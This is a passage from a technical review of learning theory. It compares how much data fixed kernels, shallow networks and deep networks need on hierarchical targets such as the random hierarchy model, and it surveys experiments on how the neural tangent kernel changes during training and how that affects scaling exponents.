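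### What the theorems assume

The proofs also rely on simplified training and, in many cases, on unusual activation functions:

| Work | Inputs | Training of hidden weights | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues (single-index case) | Gaussian | One neuron, one pass | Same function g as the target |
| Damian and colleagues, 2022 | Gaussian | One large step, then frozen | ReLU |
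| Abbe and colleagues, 2022 (sufficiency) | ±1 | One pass, then frozen | Polynomial or smooth |
| Abbe and colleagues, 2023 | Gaussian | One pass with extra projections, then frozen | Smooth |
| Lee and colleagues | Gaussian | Reused batches, then frozen | Polynomials that can differ between neurons |
| Montanari and Wang | Gaussian | All data at every step, output weights fixed | Smooth |
| Cornacchia and Massoulié (main theorem) | Clustered | One step, then frozen | Polynomial |

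Freezing the hidden layer makes the second stage a linear fit, which is much easier to analyse, but the resulting theorems might be misleading about ordinary training, where both layers change together. The available simulations show little sign of this. Abbe and colleagues (2023) and Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers at once and saw the behaviour they expected. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network on z³ − 3z. With reused data, it reached low test error from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, whereas one-pass training failed to find θ even with far more examples. These experiments used synthetic targets of the kind the theorems describe, so they test the assumptions about training but not those about data.

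The activation functions in these results can be very different from those used in practice. Ben Arous and colleagues train a single neuron whose activation is the target's own function g, so the only unknown is the direction. Lee and colleagues do not assume that g is known, but they use polynomial activations whose degree must depend on the degree of g. The main sufficiency theorem of Abbe and colleagues (2022) uses a polynomial activation of degree 2^(8P) for P relevant coordinates, which is about 17 million for P = 3. They explain how to extend the result to more general smooth activations, and for simple staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ they need only a smooth activation with nonzero derivatives at zero.

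Damian and colleagues' 2022 theorem is the best evidence that the advantage does not depend on such choices. It uses ReLU and still reduces the number of samples needed from dᵏ to about d² for a fixed number of relevant directions. Its training procedure is artificial but does not require knowing those directions. The assumption that the inputs carry no information about the target matters more, because changing the variance of a single coordinate can remove most of the advantage. We can also infer little about depth from these savings. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that shallow networks can often learn targets with a few relevant directions efficiently, so a test of depth needs a different kind of target.

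## Whether depth saves more data on hierarchical tasks

To test whether depth saves data, theorists use targets that depend on intermediate quantities too complicated for one hidden layer to capture by learning a few input directions. On several families of such targets, deep networks appear to need far less data than fixed kernels. The evidence that they also need less data than shallow networks that learn features is weaker, because most of it consists of heuristic arguments and small experiments.

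### Representing a target and learning it

Deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer neurons than shallow ones. The tent function, for example, rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. Applying it 20 times in a row gives a zigzag with 1,048,576 straight segments. A network with 20 hidden layers can compute this zigzag with 40 neurons. A network with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons can produce at most n + 1 segments, so it needs more than a million neurons.

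The zigzag is still hard to learn despite this advantage. Each segment is about a millionth of the interval wide, so the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs look like random numbers, whatever the network's depth. Ren and colleagues note that Telgarsky's 2016 theorem separating deep networks from much shallower ones concerns only what networks can represent and relies on extreme oscillations of this kind.

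*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) describes a proven advantage of depth for trained networks. Safran and Lee studied functions that indicate whether the length of the input exceeds a threshold. Gradient descent on a three-layer network learns certain functions of this type efficiently, while two-layer networks of polynomial size cannot even approximate them. The only intermediate quantity in these functions is the input's length, so the result doesn't show how much data depth saves when the network has to discover a less obvious one.

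### Polynomials of polynomials

Wang and colleagues consider labels of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d Gaussian coordinates and g is a polynomial of degree r in one variable. The label can have degree kr, so a fixed rotation-invariant kernel needs about d^(kr) examples. They prove that a three-layer network needs only about d^k, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about as many as a kernel method would need to learn p from labels equal to p(x).

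Suppose d = 100, q is again (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀)/√50, and the label is q³. The label has degree six, so the kernel rate is 10¹² examples, compared with 10,000 for the network. The network's first hidden layer stays frozen at its random starting weights, so the first stage of training is a form of kernel regression. With about d² examples, this stage can capture only the part of the label with degree two or less. For q³ this part is 3.12q, which accounts for about 58% of the label's variance. A kernel method with this much data can learn only this part, but the network passes the result to a second hidden layer, which only has to fit a cubic curve in one variable.

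The method relies on q being a sum of many small independent terms, which makes it approximately Gaussian. The low-degree part of g(q) is then close to a multiple of q, with a coefficient roughly equal to the average of z × g(z) for a standard Gaussian z. For the label q² this average is zero, so the first stage recovers no information about q from d² examples, although Neural Low-Degree Filtering can find q.

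The proof requires Gaussian inputs and an inner polynomial that is a balanced sum of about d independent pieces. For quadratic p, the d² rate is the best any method could achieve, since p has about d²/2 unknown coefficients. An earlier guarantee for three-layer networks needed d⁴. The advantage over kernels is proved, but Wang and colleagues do not prove that two-layer networks would do worse. They say only that existing guarantees for two-layer networks require a target that depends on a few directions.

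### Gaussian targets with several levels

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) compares kernels, two-layer networks and three-layer networks on the same target function. The function projects d Gaussian coordinates onto a smaller number of directions, d^ε, with ε between 0 and 1. It then applies a fixed polynomial to each projection, sums the results into a single number h, and applies a function g to h.

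In the main example, ε = 1/2, the polynomial has a quadratic and a cubic part, and g is tanh. With d = 100 there are ten directions. A fixed kernel needs about d² = 10,000 examples to learn the quadratic part of the label and d³ = 1,000,000 to learn the cubic part. A two-layer network can find the ten directions from about 1,000 examples, because they are described by 100 × 10 = 1,000 numbers. After that it acts like a kernel method in ten dimensions, so 10³ = 1,000 examples are also enough for the cubic part. The tanh adds terms of degree six and above, which would take the two-layer network at least 10⁶ examples. A three-layer network can avoid needing that many by forming h in its second hidden layer, which leaves only a function of one variable to fit.

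The argument for the two-layer network is heuristic. For three-layer networks, Dandi and colleagues (2025) prove the predicted rate for targets of this type when gradient descent trains one layer at a time. Tanh fails one of the theorem's several technical conditions, although the researchers expect that they could relax that condition. The proof also rescales the second layer's gradient to correct for correlations among the features. Without this correction, the rate in the example rises from d^1.5 to d³.

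Their simulations used ordinary minibatch training without these adjustments. Both networks began to learn at about d^1.5 examples, and the three-layer network then reached a lower error than the theory predicts for the best two-layer network. Training all the layers of a three-layer network together produced a similar reduction in dimension. For targets with more levels, Dandi and colleagues prove only that a network can recover the next feature if the layers below have already recovered theirs perfectly.

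Tabanelli and colleagues study a harder target, whose first level is nonlinear. For d = 100 and ε = 1/2, it has ten hidden features, each a random quadratic function of the input. Another random quadratic function combines those ten features into a single number, and the label is either that number or a function of it. Each hidden feature has 5,050 coefficients, so the first level has 50,500 unknowns, while the second has only 55. A kernel method doesn't use this structure, so it has to fit about 4.4 million patterns of degree four.

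Tabanelli and colleagues replace gradient descent with a method closely related to Neural Low-Degree Filtering. The method first filters all quadratic functions of the input, then filters the features it has recovered. Counting the unknowns suggests that it needs about d^(2+ε) examples.

Recursive feature machines, which reweight input directions using the gradients of a fitted function, probably do no better than a fixed kernel on this target. Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a simpler target, a quadratic function of a few directions. With 1,000 coordinates, one relevant direction and 50,000 examples, the estimated quadratic function has about 500,000 coefficients, and the squared size of their combined noise is about ten times that of the signal. A function fitted with a quadratic kernel keeps all this noise, so its gradients contain little information about the relevant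 direction. But in any single direction, the noise is at most about a fifth as large as the signal. Filtering keeps only the leading eigenvector of its moment matrix, so it can find the right direction with far fewer examples than the d² that a recursive feature machine needs, where d is the number of coordinates.

The table gives the rates for both hierarchical targets when ε = 1/2 and, in brackets, the number of examples for d = 100, without constants or logarithmic factors:

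| Learner | Target with ten directions | Target with ten quadratic features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d³ (1,000,000) for the cubic part | d⁴ (100,000,000), proved |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 (1,000) for the cubic part, d³ for the next part, both heuristic | No established rate |
| Recursive feature machine | No established rate | d⁴ (100,000,000), expected |
| Layerwise learner with a stage for each level | d^1.5 (1,000) for the whole target, proved for similar targets | d^2.5 (100,000), partly conjectured |

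The last entry depends on a conjecture. Tabanelli and colleagues prove that the label-weighted moment matrix has the right values along the true features, and that the second stage works if it receives those features. They do not prove that the matrix's leading eigenvectors are the true features; noise could in principle produce larger eigenvalues in other directions. Dandi and colleagues (2026) describe the recovery of the features as proved, but Tabanelli and colleagues, in a more recent paper, treat it as a conjecture.

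The proved bounds hold only for ε between 0 and 1/3. They include an error term of about d₁^1.5/√d, where d₁ is the number of hidden features. With ten features and 100 coordinates, this term is about 3, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything in this case. Simulations suggest that the method still works there. With 80 to 140 coordinates and ε = 1/2, the error fell once there were about d^2.5 training examples, and the recovered features began to match the true ones at about the same point. With 100 coordinates and a million examples, ten eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest.

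### The random hierarchy model

Polynomial targets have only a few levels. For deeper hierarchies, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. The model works like a simple grammar. It starts from a class label and replaces it with s symbols, using one of m production rules for that label. It then replaces each symbol in the same way, with a new set of rules at each level. After L rounds, the result is a string of s^L symbols. The network receives this string as input and has to recover the class.

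Suppose class 1 can become *ab* or *ac*, and class 2 can become *aa* or *bc*. In the next round, *a* can become *xy* or *zz*, and *b* can become *yx* or *zy*. The pairs *xy* and *zz* are synonyms because both stand for *a*, and swapping them never changes the class. No pair can come from two different symbols, so a learner that identifies the synonyms can replace each pair with a single symbol, halving the length of the input, and repeat this until only the class is left.

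A learner can identify the synonyms without seeing *a* or *b*, by grouping pairs according to how often they occur with each class. If both classes are equally common, an input that begins with *a* in the middle row belongs to class 1 two-thirds of the time. Strings that begin with *xy* therefore also belong to class 1 two-thirds of the time, as do strings that begin with *zz*. Strings that begin with *yx* or *zy* never belong to class 1.

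With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, the input has eight symbols. If there are also four classes and four symbols at each level, the grammar can produce 4⁸ = 65,536 different strings. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about m^L examples per class, which is 64 per class and 256 in total here. Shallow networks are thought to need a number proportional to m^(s^L), which is 65,536. Adding a fourth level would raise m^L to 256 and m^(s^L) to about 4.3 billion.

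A signal-to-noise argument explains the figure for deep networks. With 256 examples, each combination of a class and a pair occurs about four times at a given position. Random counts of this size vary by about two, or 50%. The grammar has 64 ways to get from a class to a pair at that position, and there are 16 pairs, so about four ways lead to each pair. This number also varies by about 50% from pair to pair, because the rules are random. So at 256 examples, the real differences between pairs are about as large as the noise. The argument treats the choices at different levels as independent and is accurate only for large m.

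In the experiments, convolutional networks with L + 1 layers reached low error with close to the predicted number of examples across a range of values for m, L and the number of classes. Fully connected networks with more than L layers behaved similarly. Two-layer networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible strings. Cagnetta and colleagues tested them only on hierarchies with two levels and pairs of symbols, so the claim about much deeper hierarchies is an extrapolation.

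Depth was not enough without feature learning, because the deep convolutional networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained in the lazy regime needed a number of examples that grew exponentially with the input length, even though their architecture matched the tree. In the rich regime, the hidden layers learned the synonyms. Swapping synonyms at the lowest level stopped affecting the second layer at about the same number of examples at which test error fell. Swaps at higher levels also stopped affecting later layers. Different layers captured different levels of the hierarchy, but all the levels became learnable at about the same data size, so the network did not learn them one after another as the training set grew.

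These results are hard to explain by a few relevant directions, because the class depends on every position in the string. Smoothness does not explain them either, since changing one symbol can change the class. In the example with 65,536 strings, every possible string is valid, so the inputs do not lie on a lower-dimensional surface that would help a kernel method.

### A proof for deep networks

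Ren and colleagues prove that deep convolutional networks can learn such grammars from about m^L examples, times factors that grow more slowly. The grouping of symbols into blocks of s is built into their network, but it has to learn the production rules. Training starts with the layer closest to the input. Each layer learns to predict the class from the first group of symbols alone, by linear regression on random features. The layer's output for a group approximates the probability of each class given that group. Synonyms have the same class probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same output, which serves as a single symbol for the next layer.

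Small differences between the outputs for synonyms could grow from layer to layer. To prevent this, each layer uses random cosine and sine features that map nearby outputs to nearly the same vector and distant outputs to nearly perpendicular ones. The accuracy needed at one level then depends only logarithmically on the accuracy needed at the next, so the errors stay small. The lowest level needs the most data because its symbols are furthest from the class. With m = 4 and three levels, the three stages need examples in the ratio 64 : 16 : 4, so the first stage uses 76% of the data.

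The theorem requires groups that are not synonyms to have sufficiently different class probabilities. The rules need not be random, but Ren and colleagues show that random rules very probably satisfy this condition when the number of rules, the number of symbols and the group size grow slowly with the input length.

The proof for deep networks explains how they succeed on the random hierarchy model. Nobody has proved that shallow networks, even wide ones, need exponentially many examples on it, so that half of the claimed separation is still a conjecture. In 2016 Mossel proved a separation between classes of deep and shallow algorithms on a similar model, but according to Ren and colleagues, he left open how this result relates to networks trained by gradient descent.

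### Labels for the intermediate steps

Very deep hierarchies are a problem even for deep networks, because m^L grows exponentially with the number of levels. More detailed labels can remove this obstacle. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, considers tasks in which every example has many yes-or-no labels. The simplest labels are threshold functions of low-degree polynomials in the input, and each of the others is a similar function of simpler labels. For example, labels for curves and dark areas in a picture might help a network learn labels for wheels and windows, which might then help it learn a label for cars.

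The earlier product of eight ±1 coordinates becomes easy to learn with such labels. With 100 coordinates, there are about 186 billion possible products of eight, and the final label alone carries no information about any smaller product. If each example also has labels for the four products of pairs and the two products of four, then each of the seven labels is a product of just two simpler values, and the first level has only 4,950 possible pairs of coordinates.

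Daniely proves that layerwise training of a residual network can learn all the labels from a polynomial number of examples, without information about which labels are simple. Earlier guarantees covered functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, whereas these hierarchies can be as deep as any circuit of polynomial size. In one version, each intermediate label is a majority vote over a random selection of the circuit's internal values rather than the result of a single step, and enough of these labels still make the task learnable.

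The main restriction is that every training example must carry all its labels. Daniely points out that a real photograph usually comes with one label, such as "dog", although "animal" would also apply. Daniely also suggests that the internet provides the many labels of varying difficulty that large language models need. This is a hypothesis about why those models work, and the theorem does not test it.

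A network might also be able to create its own intermediate labels. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares networks trained on the random hierarchy model to predict the class, hidden symbols of the input, or their own internal representation of another part of the input. In the first two cases, some of the grammar's symbols are many production rules away from what the network predicts, and each rule in between multiplies the number of examples needed by about m. In the third case, a network that has learned one level predicts symbols at that level to learn the next, so the distance stays the same.

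With m = 4 and eight classes and symbols per level, the rates give these numbers of examples, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| What the network predicts | Three levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| The class | 512 | 8.4 million |
| Hidden input symbols | 2,048 | 34 million |
| Its own representations | 512 | 512 |

Korchinski and colleagues prove the last rate for a clustering algorithm, assuming that the grammar's symbols are distinguishable from their contexts and that the clustering step is stable. In experiments on a four-level grammar, a stack of small networks trained by gradient descent matched this rate. Korchinski and colleagues also find it for data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own representations, and explain it under further assumptions. None of these methods can learn the class names from inputs alone, so they still need a final step with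 labelled examples.

The amount of data a network needs therefore depends on its training signal as well as its depth. A deep network trained only to predict the class can need thousands of times more examples than one of similar depth that learns from its own representations.

### When the labels hide the hierarchy

Hierarchical structure does not help if the labels have no detectable relation to the lower levels. In the simplest grammar where this happens, class 1 becomes *ab* or *ba*, class 2 becomes *aa* or *bb*, *a* becomes *xy* or *yx*, and *b* becomes *xx* or *yy*. Every pair of letters is equally common in both classes, so a network cannot tell from pair counts which pairs come from the same symbol. The class depends on whether the number of *x*s is odd or even, which is the parity problem.

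Cagnetta and colleagues generalized this example to larger grammars by removing all such correlations from the random hierarchy model. This left gradient descent with nothing to learn from at the lowest level, so deep convolutional networks whose architecture matched the tree did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Dandi and colleagues (2025) give a similar example among their Gaussian targets, in which the label is the sign of the product of three hidden features.

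Cryptographic functions are an extreme case. A circuit can compute them in many simple steps, but their designers try to ensure that no one can find a usable pattern in the outputs. Daniely argues that learning such a function from its final outputs alone is probably intractable, although it would be learnable with labels for enough of the intermediate steps. So no theorem can guarantee efficient learning for all hierarchical targets unless common cryptographic assumptions are false.

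### Layerwise training and matched architectures

Most of these proofs assume that each layer is trained separately, and some also assume that the network is given information about the structure of the task. Either assumption could make hierarchical learning look easier than it is in practice.

Layerwise training makes the mathematics manageable, but it isn't necessary on these tasks. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their deep networks end to end and still observed the m^L rate, and Dandi and colleagues (2025) got broadly similar results from joint and layerwise training. On photographs, experiments on backward feature correction showed that freezing layers early can hurt performance. The proofs are therefore more likely to understate what joint training can do than to overstate it, but we can't use them to predict how much later layers will improve earlier ones.

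These results differ in how much information about the target's structure the learner is given. Ren and colleagues group the symbols correctly in advance, and say that learning an unknown tree is an open problem. Tabanelli and colleagues choose input features that fit their target, although Dandi and colleagues (2026) replaced these with generic random features and still saw the error fall at about the predicted sample size. Wang and colleagues give their network a bottleneck that holds a single number, matching the one in their target. Daniely's network does not use the particular hierarchy, but requires a bound on the hierarchy's complexity.

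The success of fully connected networks on the random hierarchy model is the most useful check, because their architecture does not encode which symbols belong together. A matching convolutional structure can by itself reduce the data needed, even in the lazy regime, when the label is a sum of functions of small patches. Lazy convolutional networks fail on the random hierarchy model, which shows that this reduction does not extend to a label that combines distant patches through several levels.

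### Evidence of hierarchy in language and images

These savings matter outside synthetic tasks only if natural data contains the right kind of hierarchy. Cagnetta and colleagues roughly estimated how many training examples CIFAR-10 requires. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000, which is similar to what modern networks need. But they chose the numbers of levels and rules because they seemed reasonable, and a range this wide would fit many other theories.

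More recent work tests predictions that depend less on such choices. In 2024, Cagnetta and Wyart used the random hierarchy model to study networks that predict the next word or character. In this model, symbols that are further apart in the text have weaker correlations, so detecting them requires a larger training set. A network that sees only a short stretch of text should therefore stop improving at a predictable amount of data, once it has learned every correlation within that stretch. They found this pattern in networks trained on lines from Shakespeare's plays. In 2026, Cagnetta and others derived scaling laws for language models from the statistics of text.

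Sclocchi and co-authors looked for hierarchy in data using diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. They added noise to a text or an image and had the model restore it. If the data come from a tree, changing a symbol high in the tree should alter a whole block of the result at once, and the blocks should be largest at a particular noise level. They found such correlated changes in both text and images.

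A hierarchy would produce these findings, and data with only short-range structure probably would not. The evidence is still indirect, because correlations that weaken with distance can have other causes, and neither experiment identifies the production rules or compares a deep network with a shallow one. The findings also concern correlations within the data, whereas the m^L rate depends on correlations between low-level features and class labels.

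The model also assumes a fixed tree and no ambiguity, whereas sentences in natural language vary in structure, and a word such as "saw" can be a noun or a verb. Such differences could change how much data a network needs even if the model is broadly right. The theorems therefore give a plausible reason for depth to help with language and images, but they do not yet provide a reliable estimate of how much data it saves.

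## Whether real trained networks behave like fixed kernels

Most of the comparisons so far used artificial data, for which theorists know which features would help. Nobody knows this in advance for photographs and text, so researchers train networks on them and measure how closely the networks follow their kernels. The NTK of a randomly initialized network describes ordinary training poorly after a short initial period, but the NTK of a partly trained network can describe much of the training that follows.

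### Exact kernels on CIFAR-10

The lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they were finite and had not fitted their training data. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to calculate the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. They compared this kernel with finite networks of the same architecture, which had 1,024 channels per layer (channels are the convolutional equivalent of neurons). Some of the architectures ended in global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image:

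| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels were more accurate than the networks in the shallow architectures but less accurate in the deep ones. With pooling and at least four layers, the networks were five to seven points more accurate. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but did not improve the kernel's. This is consistent with the idea that depth helps mainly when features can change, although deeper networks also differ in how easily they train. The three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data, which may partly explain why the kernel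 did better there.

Arora and colleagues also turned off data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images) and batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. This made the comparison a fairer test of features but removed tools that ordinary networks rely on.

Computing the kernel exactly matters because a finite linearized network can perform much worse than the infinite-width kernel. Arora and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by about five percentage points even on the easy task of telling airplanes from cars. The results of Chizat and colleagues on lazy networks therefore probably understate how well a fixed kernel can perform.

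### Better kernels without trained features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, improved the kernels by also building in the fact that moving an object a few pixels in a photograph doesn't change what it is. They averaged the kernel over small shifts of both images. If the shifts cover the whole image and wrap around at the edges, the predictions are exactly those of kernel regression on a data set containing every shifted copy. For CIFAR-10, that data set would have about 51 million images and its table of similarities about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the averaged kernel needs only the 2.5 billion entries for the original images.

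They also preprocessed the images with 2,048 small patches cut at random from the training photographs, which served as filters for an extra first layer. Choosing the patches required images but no labels. For a kernel with eight convolutional layers and shifts of up to 12 pixels, the improvements were:

| Kernel | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pooling | 65.5% |
| Averaged over shifts | 80.6% |
| Shifts and mirror images | 82.1% |
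| Shifts, mirror images and patch filters | 88.9% |

The last result matched AlexNet, a trained network from 2012. It came from the Gaussian-process kernel, which describes a network whose hidden layers stay random. The best NTK result was slightly lower, at 88.4%, so training the hidden layers lazily gave no advantage here.

These changes raised accuracy by 23 points, several times the gap that Arora and colleagues found between kernels and networks with pooling. A kernel's accuracy on a single data set therefore depends heavily on what its designer built in, and can't show by itself whether a network with similar accuracy has learned features.

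Kernel regression needs so much memory and computing time that for years it could not be run on larger data sets. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) spread the calculation over many processors and reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies. The ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in the experiment by Chizat and colleagues had about the same accuracy, although the two results come from different training setups.

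### Why some comparisons favour kernels

Architecture matters, as the shallow networks above show. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) found that infinite-width kernels outperform fully connected networks but do worse than convolutional ones. It also found that large learning rates and weight decay break the correspondence between networks and kernels. Experiments with small learning rates and no weight decay are therefore more likely to show kernel-like behaviour.

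*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (Wang, Engel and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the optimizer and its learning rate can affect what a network learns. The experiments trained a network with 1,500 hidden neurons on 2,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 coordinates each, always from the same starting weights. The labels depended mainly on one hidden direction. Kernel regression with the initial NTK had a test error of 0.319. Gradient descent with a small learning rate left the spectrum of the weights and kernels almost unchanged, and its error was 0.36 to 0.37, worse than the kernel's. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 22 lowered the error to 0.238. One eigenvalue of the kernel then separated from the rest, and its eigenvector aligned with the hidden direction. Training with Adam gave a still lower error of 0.211.

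Every run used the same architecture, data and starting weights, so any claim that a network of a certain width is "in the kernel regime" is incomplete without the training method.

### How the kernel changes during training

Tracking the NTK through training gives more information than final accuracy alone. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked it for several image networks, mainly ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treated each matrix of kernel values as a vector and measured the distance between two matrices as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so multiplying the whole kernel by a constant counts as no change.

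The kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and more slowly afterwards, but it never stopped changing. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual practice of lowering the rate late in training does not explain it.

To find out whether the changes were useful, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to some epoch, then switched to its linearization at that point, which fixed the kernel from then on. Switching after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than using the initial kernel. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs matched a full run of 200 epochs. Fort and colleagues stopped each linearized run at its lowest test error, which gave those runs an advantage.

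During the first few epochs, a nonlinear network trained with a very small learning rate still did better than a linearized one, so large steps alone do not explain why the kernel description fails there. The random order of the training data also had the most influence during this period. Two copies of a network made in the first two or three epochs, then trained on different random batches, ended in separate regions of low loss, while copies made later ended in the same region.

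Later work complicates the picture these results suggest, of a rich phase followed by a lazy one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and compared kernels from many pairs of times. After about 2,000 steps, the distance from any chosen reference kernel first rose and then stayed nearly constant. The kernel was still changing, but within a narrow range that they call a cone.

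A kernel that fluctuated randomly around a fixed average would produce similar distances. If the fluctuation were 30% as large as the average, two kernels far enough apart in time for their fluctuations to be unrelated would have a distance of 1 − 1/1.09, or about 0.08, however long training continued. But random fluctuation would not be expected to improve the kernel, and Zhou and colleagues found that switching to linearized training later generally improved the network's performance, and that this held even for switches after step 2,000. The late changes therefore seem to be useful. Fort and colleagues also found that delaying the switch from epoch 4 to epoch 30 or later helped.

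Not every network shows the two phases. When Zhou and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits, the kernel kept changing throughout training, with no clear division into phases.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, question whether there is a transition at all. They extracted the NTK of a convolutional network at many points in training and ran kernel regression with each one on all 64,000 training images. For about the first 140 steps, or half an epoch, the network behaved much like its initial kernel. After that, the test error of the extracted kernels fell in a roughly straight line against training time on a log-log plot, with no slowdown in the period they studied.

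Such a straight line looks like a sudden slowdown when plotted on linear axes. If error falls as t^(−0.3), for example, it drops by 19% between epochs 1 and 2 but by only 0.3% between epochs 100 and 101. Vyas and colleagues say their experiments are compatible with the earlier ones. The dispute is over whether the fast and slow periods involve different processes, and the logarithmic plot suggests that one continuous process could produce both.

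### How fast error falls with more data

Vyas and colleagues also compared how networks and kernels improve as the training set grows. Comparing accuracies at a single size can mislead, because the method that is worse at that size may be better with more data. Test error often falls roughly as n^(−b), where n is the number of examples, and the exponent b tends to depend less on training details than the error does.

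They used the dog and horse images from CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The network was a small convolutional one with 64 channels in its first layer, in the NTK parametrization, so that it would become a fixed-kernel method at infinite width. The last column shows how much more data each exponent implies for halving the error:

| Method | Exponent b | Extra data to halve the error |
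|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Initial NTK of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage at different widths and learning rates. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. It was 0.262 when the learning rate was ten times lower and 0.333 when it was three times higher.

In theory, the network must approach its kernel as its width grows, so extra width must at some point make it worse. Vyas and colleagues saw this in networks trained on 4,000 images. Increasing the width at first lowered the test error, but then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer on photographs of house numbers, where networks with up to 4,096 channels had to tell odd digits from even ones. The fixed-kernel theorem therefore holds for these networks, but at ordinary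 widths they are far from the limit it describes.

Vyas and colleagues confirmed that the NTK of a trained network, when fitted to the same examples, was about as accurate as the network. The network could therefore still be described as a kernel method with a better kernel, although no single learned kernel reproduced its whole learning curve. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on up to about a million images, extracted each one's final NTK and fitted it to 500 fresh examples. The larger the original training set, the lower the error, so the kernel itself kept improving with more data.

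They also froze a kernel after training on 16,000 images and measured how quickly its error fell with more data, finding an exponent of only 0.103. This exponent is hard to interpret because a kernel that already contains information from 16,000 labels starts with a low error on small data sets and has less room to improve. The improvement on 500 fresh examples is better evidence that the amount of data affects the quality of the kernel. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also finds that larger data sets lower the NTK's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of its weight.

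### Hard and easy targets

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* explains when feature learning should change such an exponent and when it should only lower the error by a constant factor. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan start from the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α), and the target's variance beyond the first k eigenfunctions is proportional to k^(−αβ). When β is large, the target is easy for the kernel because most of the target's variance lies along eigenfunctions that the kernel learns early.

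With a fixed kernel, training for time t learns the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above about 1/t. There are about t^(1/α) of them, so the remaining loss is about t^(−β).

If features can change, the remaining error also makes the kernel grow. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ). When β is less than 1, the error lasts long enough for the kernel to keep growing, at a rate that makes its size proportional to t^(1−χ). Training for a time t then has the same effect as training a fixed kernel for a time t^(2−χ), and the loss is t^(−β(2−χ)). The two expressions for the loss must agree, so χ = β(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1 + β). When β is above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at β. One formula covers both cases:

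loss ∝ t^(−β · max{1, 2/(1 + β)}).

For β = 0.5, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67, so reducing the loss tenfold takes 32 times as much training instead of 100. As β approaches zero, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent. In this model every step uses fresh examples, so training longer also means using more data. The formula assumes a very large network. A finite network eventually reaches a minimum loss set by its size, and feature learning does not change how that minimum falls as the network grows.

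Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks of depth four and width 512 that learned functions on a circle. It accurately predicted the exponents for both easy and hard targets. It also worked for networks trained on a million artificially generated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, the loss of convolutional networks fell as predicted at first, then faster, probably because features in the model can only be combinations of the initial ones, while a real network can form others.

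Real image tasks usually have β below 1, so the theory predicts that a lazy network will improve too slowly on them, as Vyas and colleagues observed. The two comparisons differ, though, because Vyas and colleagues reused a fixed set of images. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient steps, whereas most large models use cross-entropy and Adam.

The formula implies that the architecture with the better exponent under lazy training also has the better exponent under rich training, because 2β/(1 + β) rises with β. If this were generally true, researchers could use kernels to choose architectures with less compute. The results of Arora and colleagues give a reason for caution. Among the architectures without pooling, the one with 21 layers gave the most accurate network but the least accurate kernel. However, these accuracies were measured at one data size, so they do not directly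 test a prediction about exponents.

### Agreement between widths

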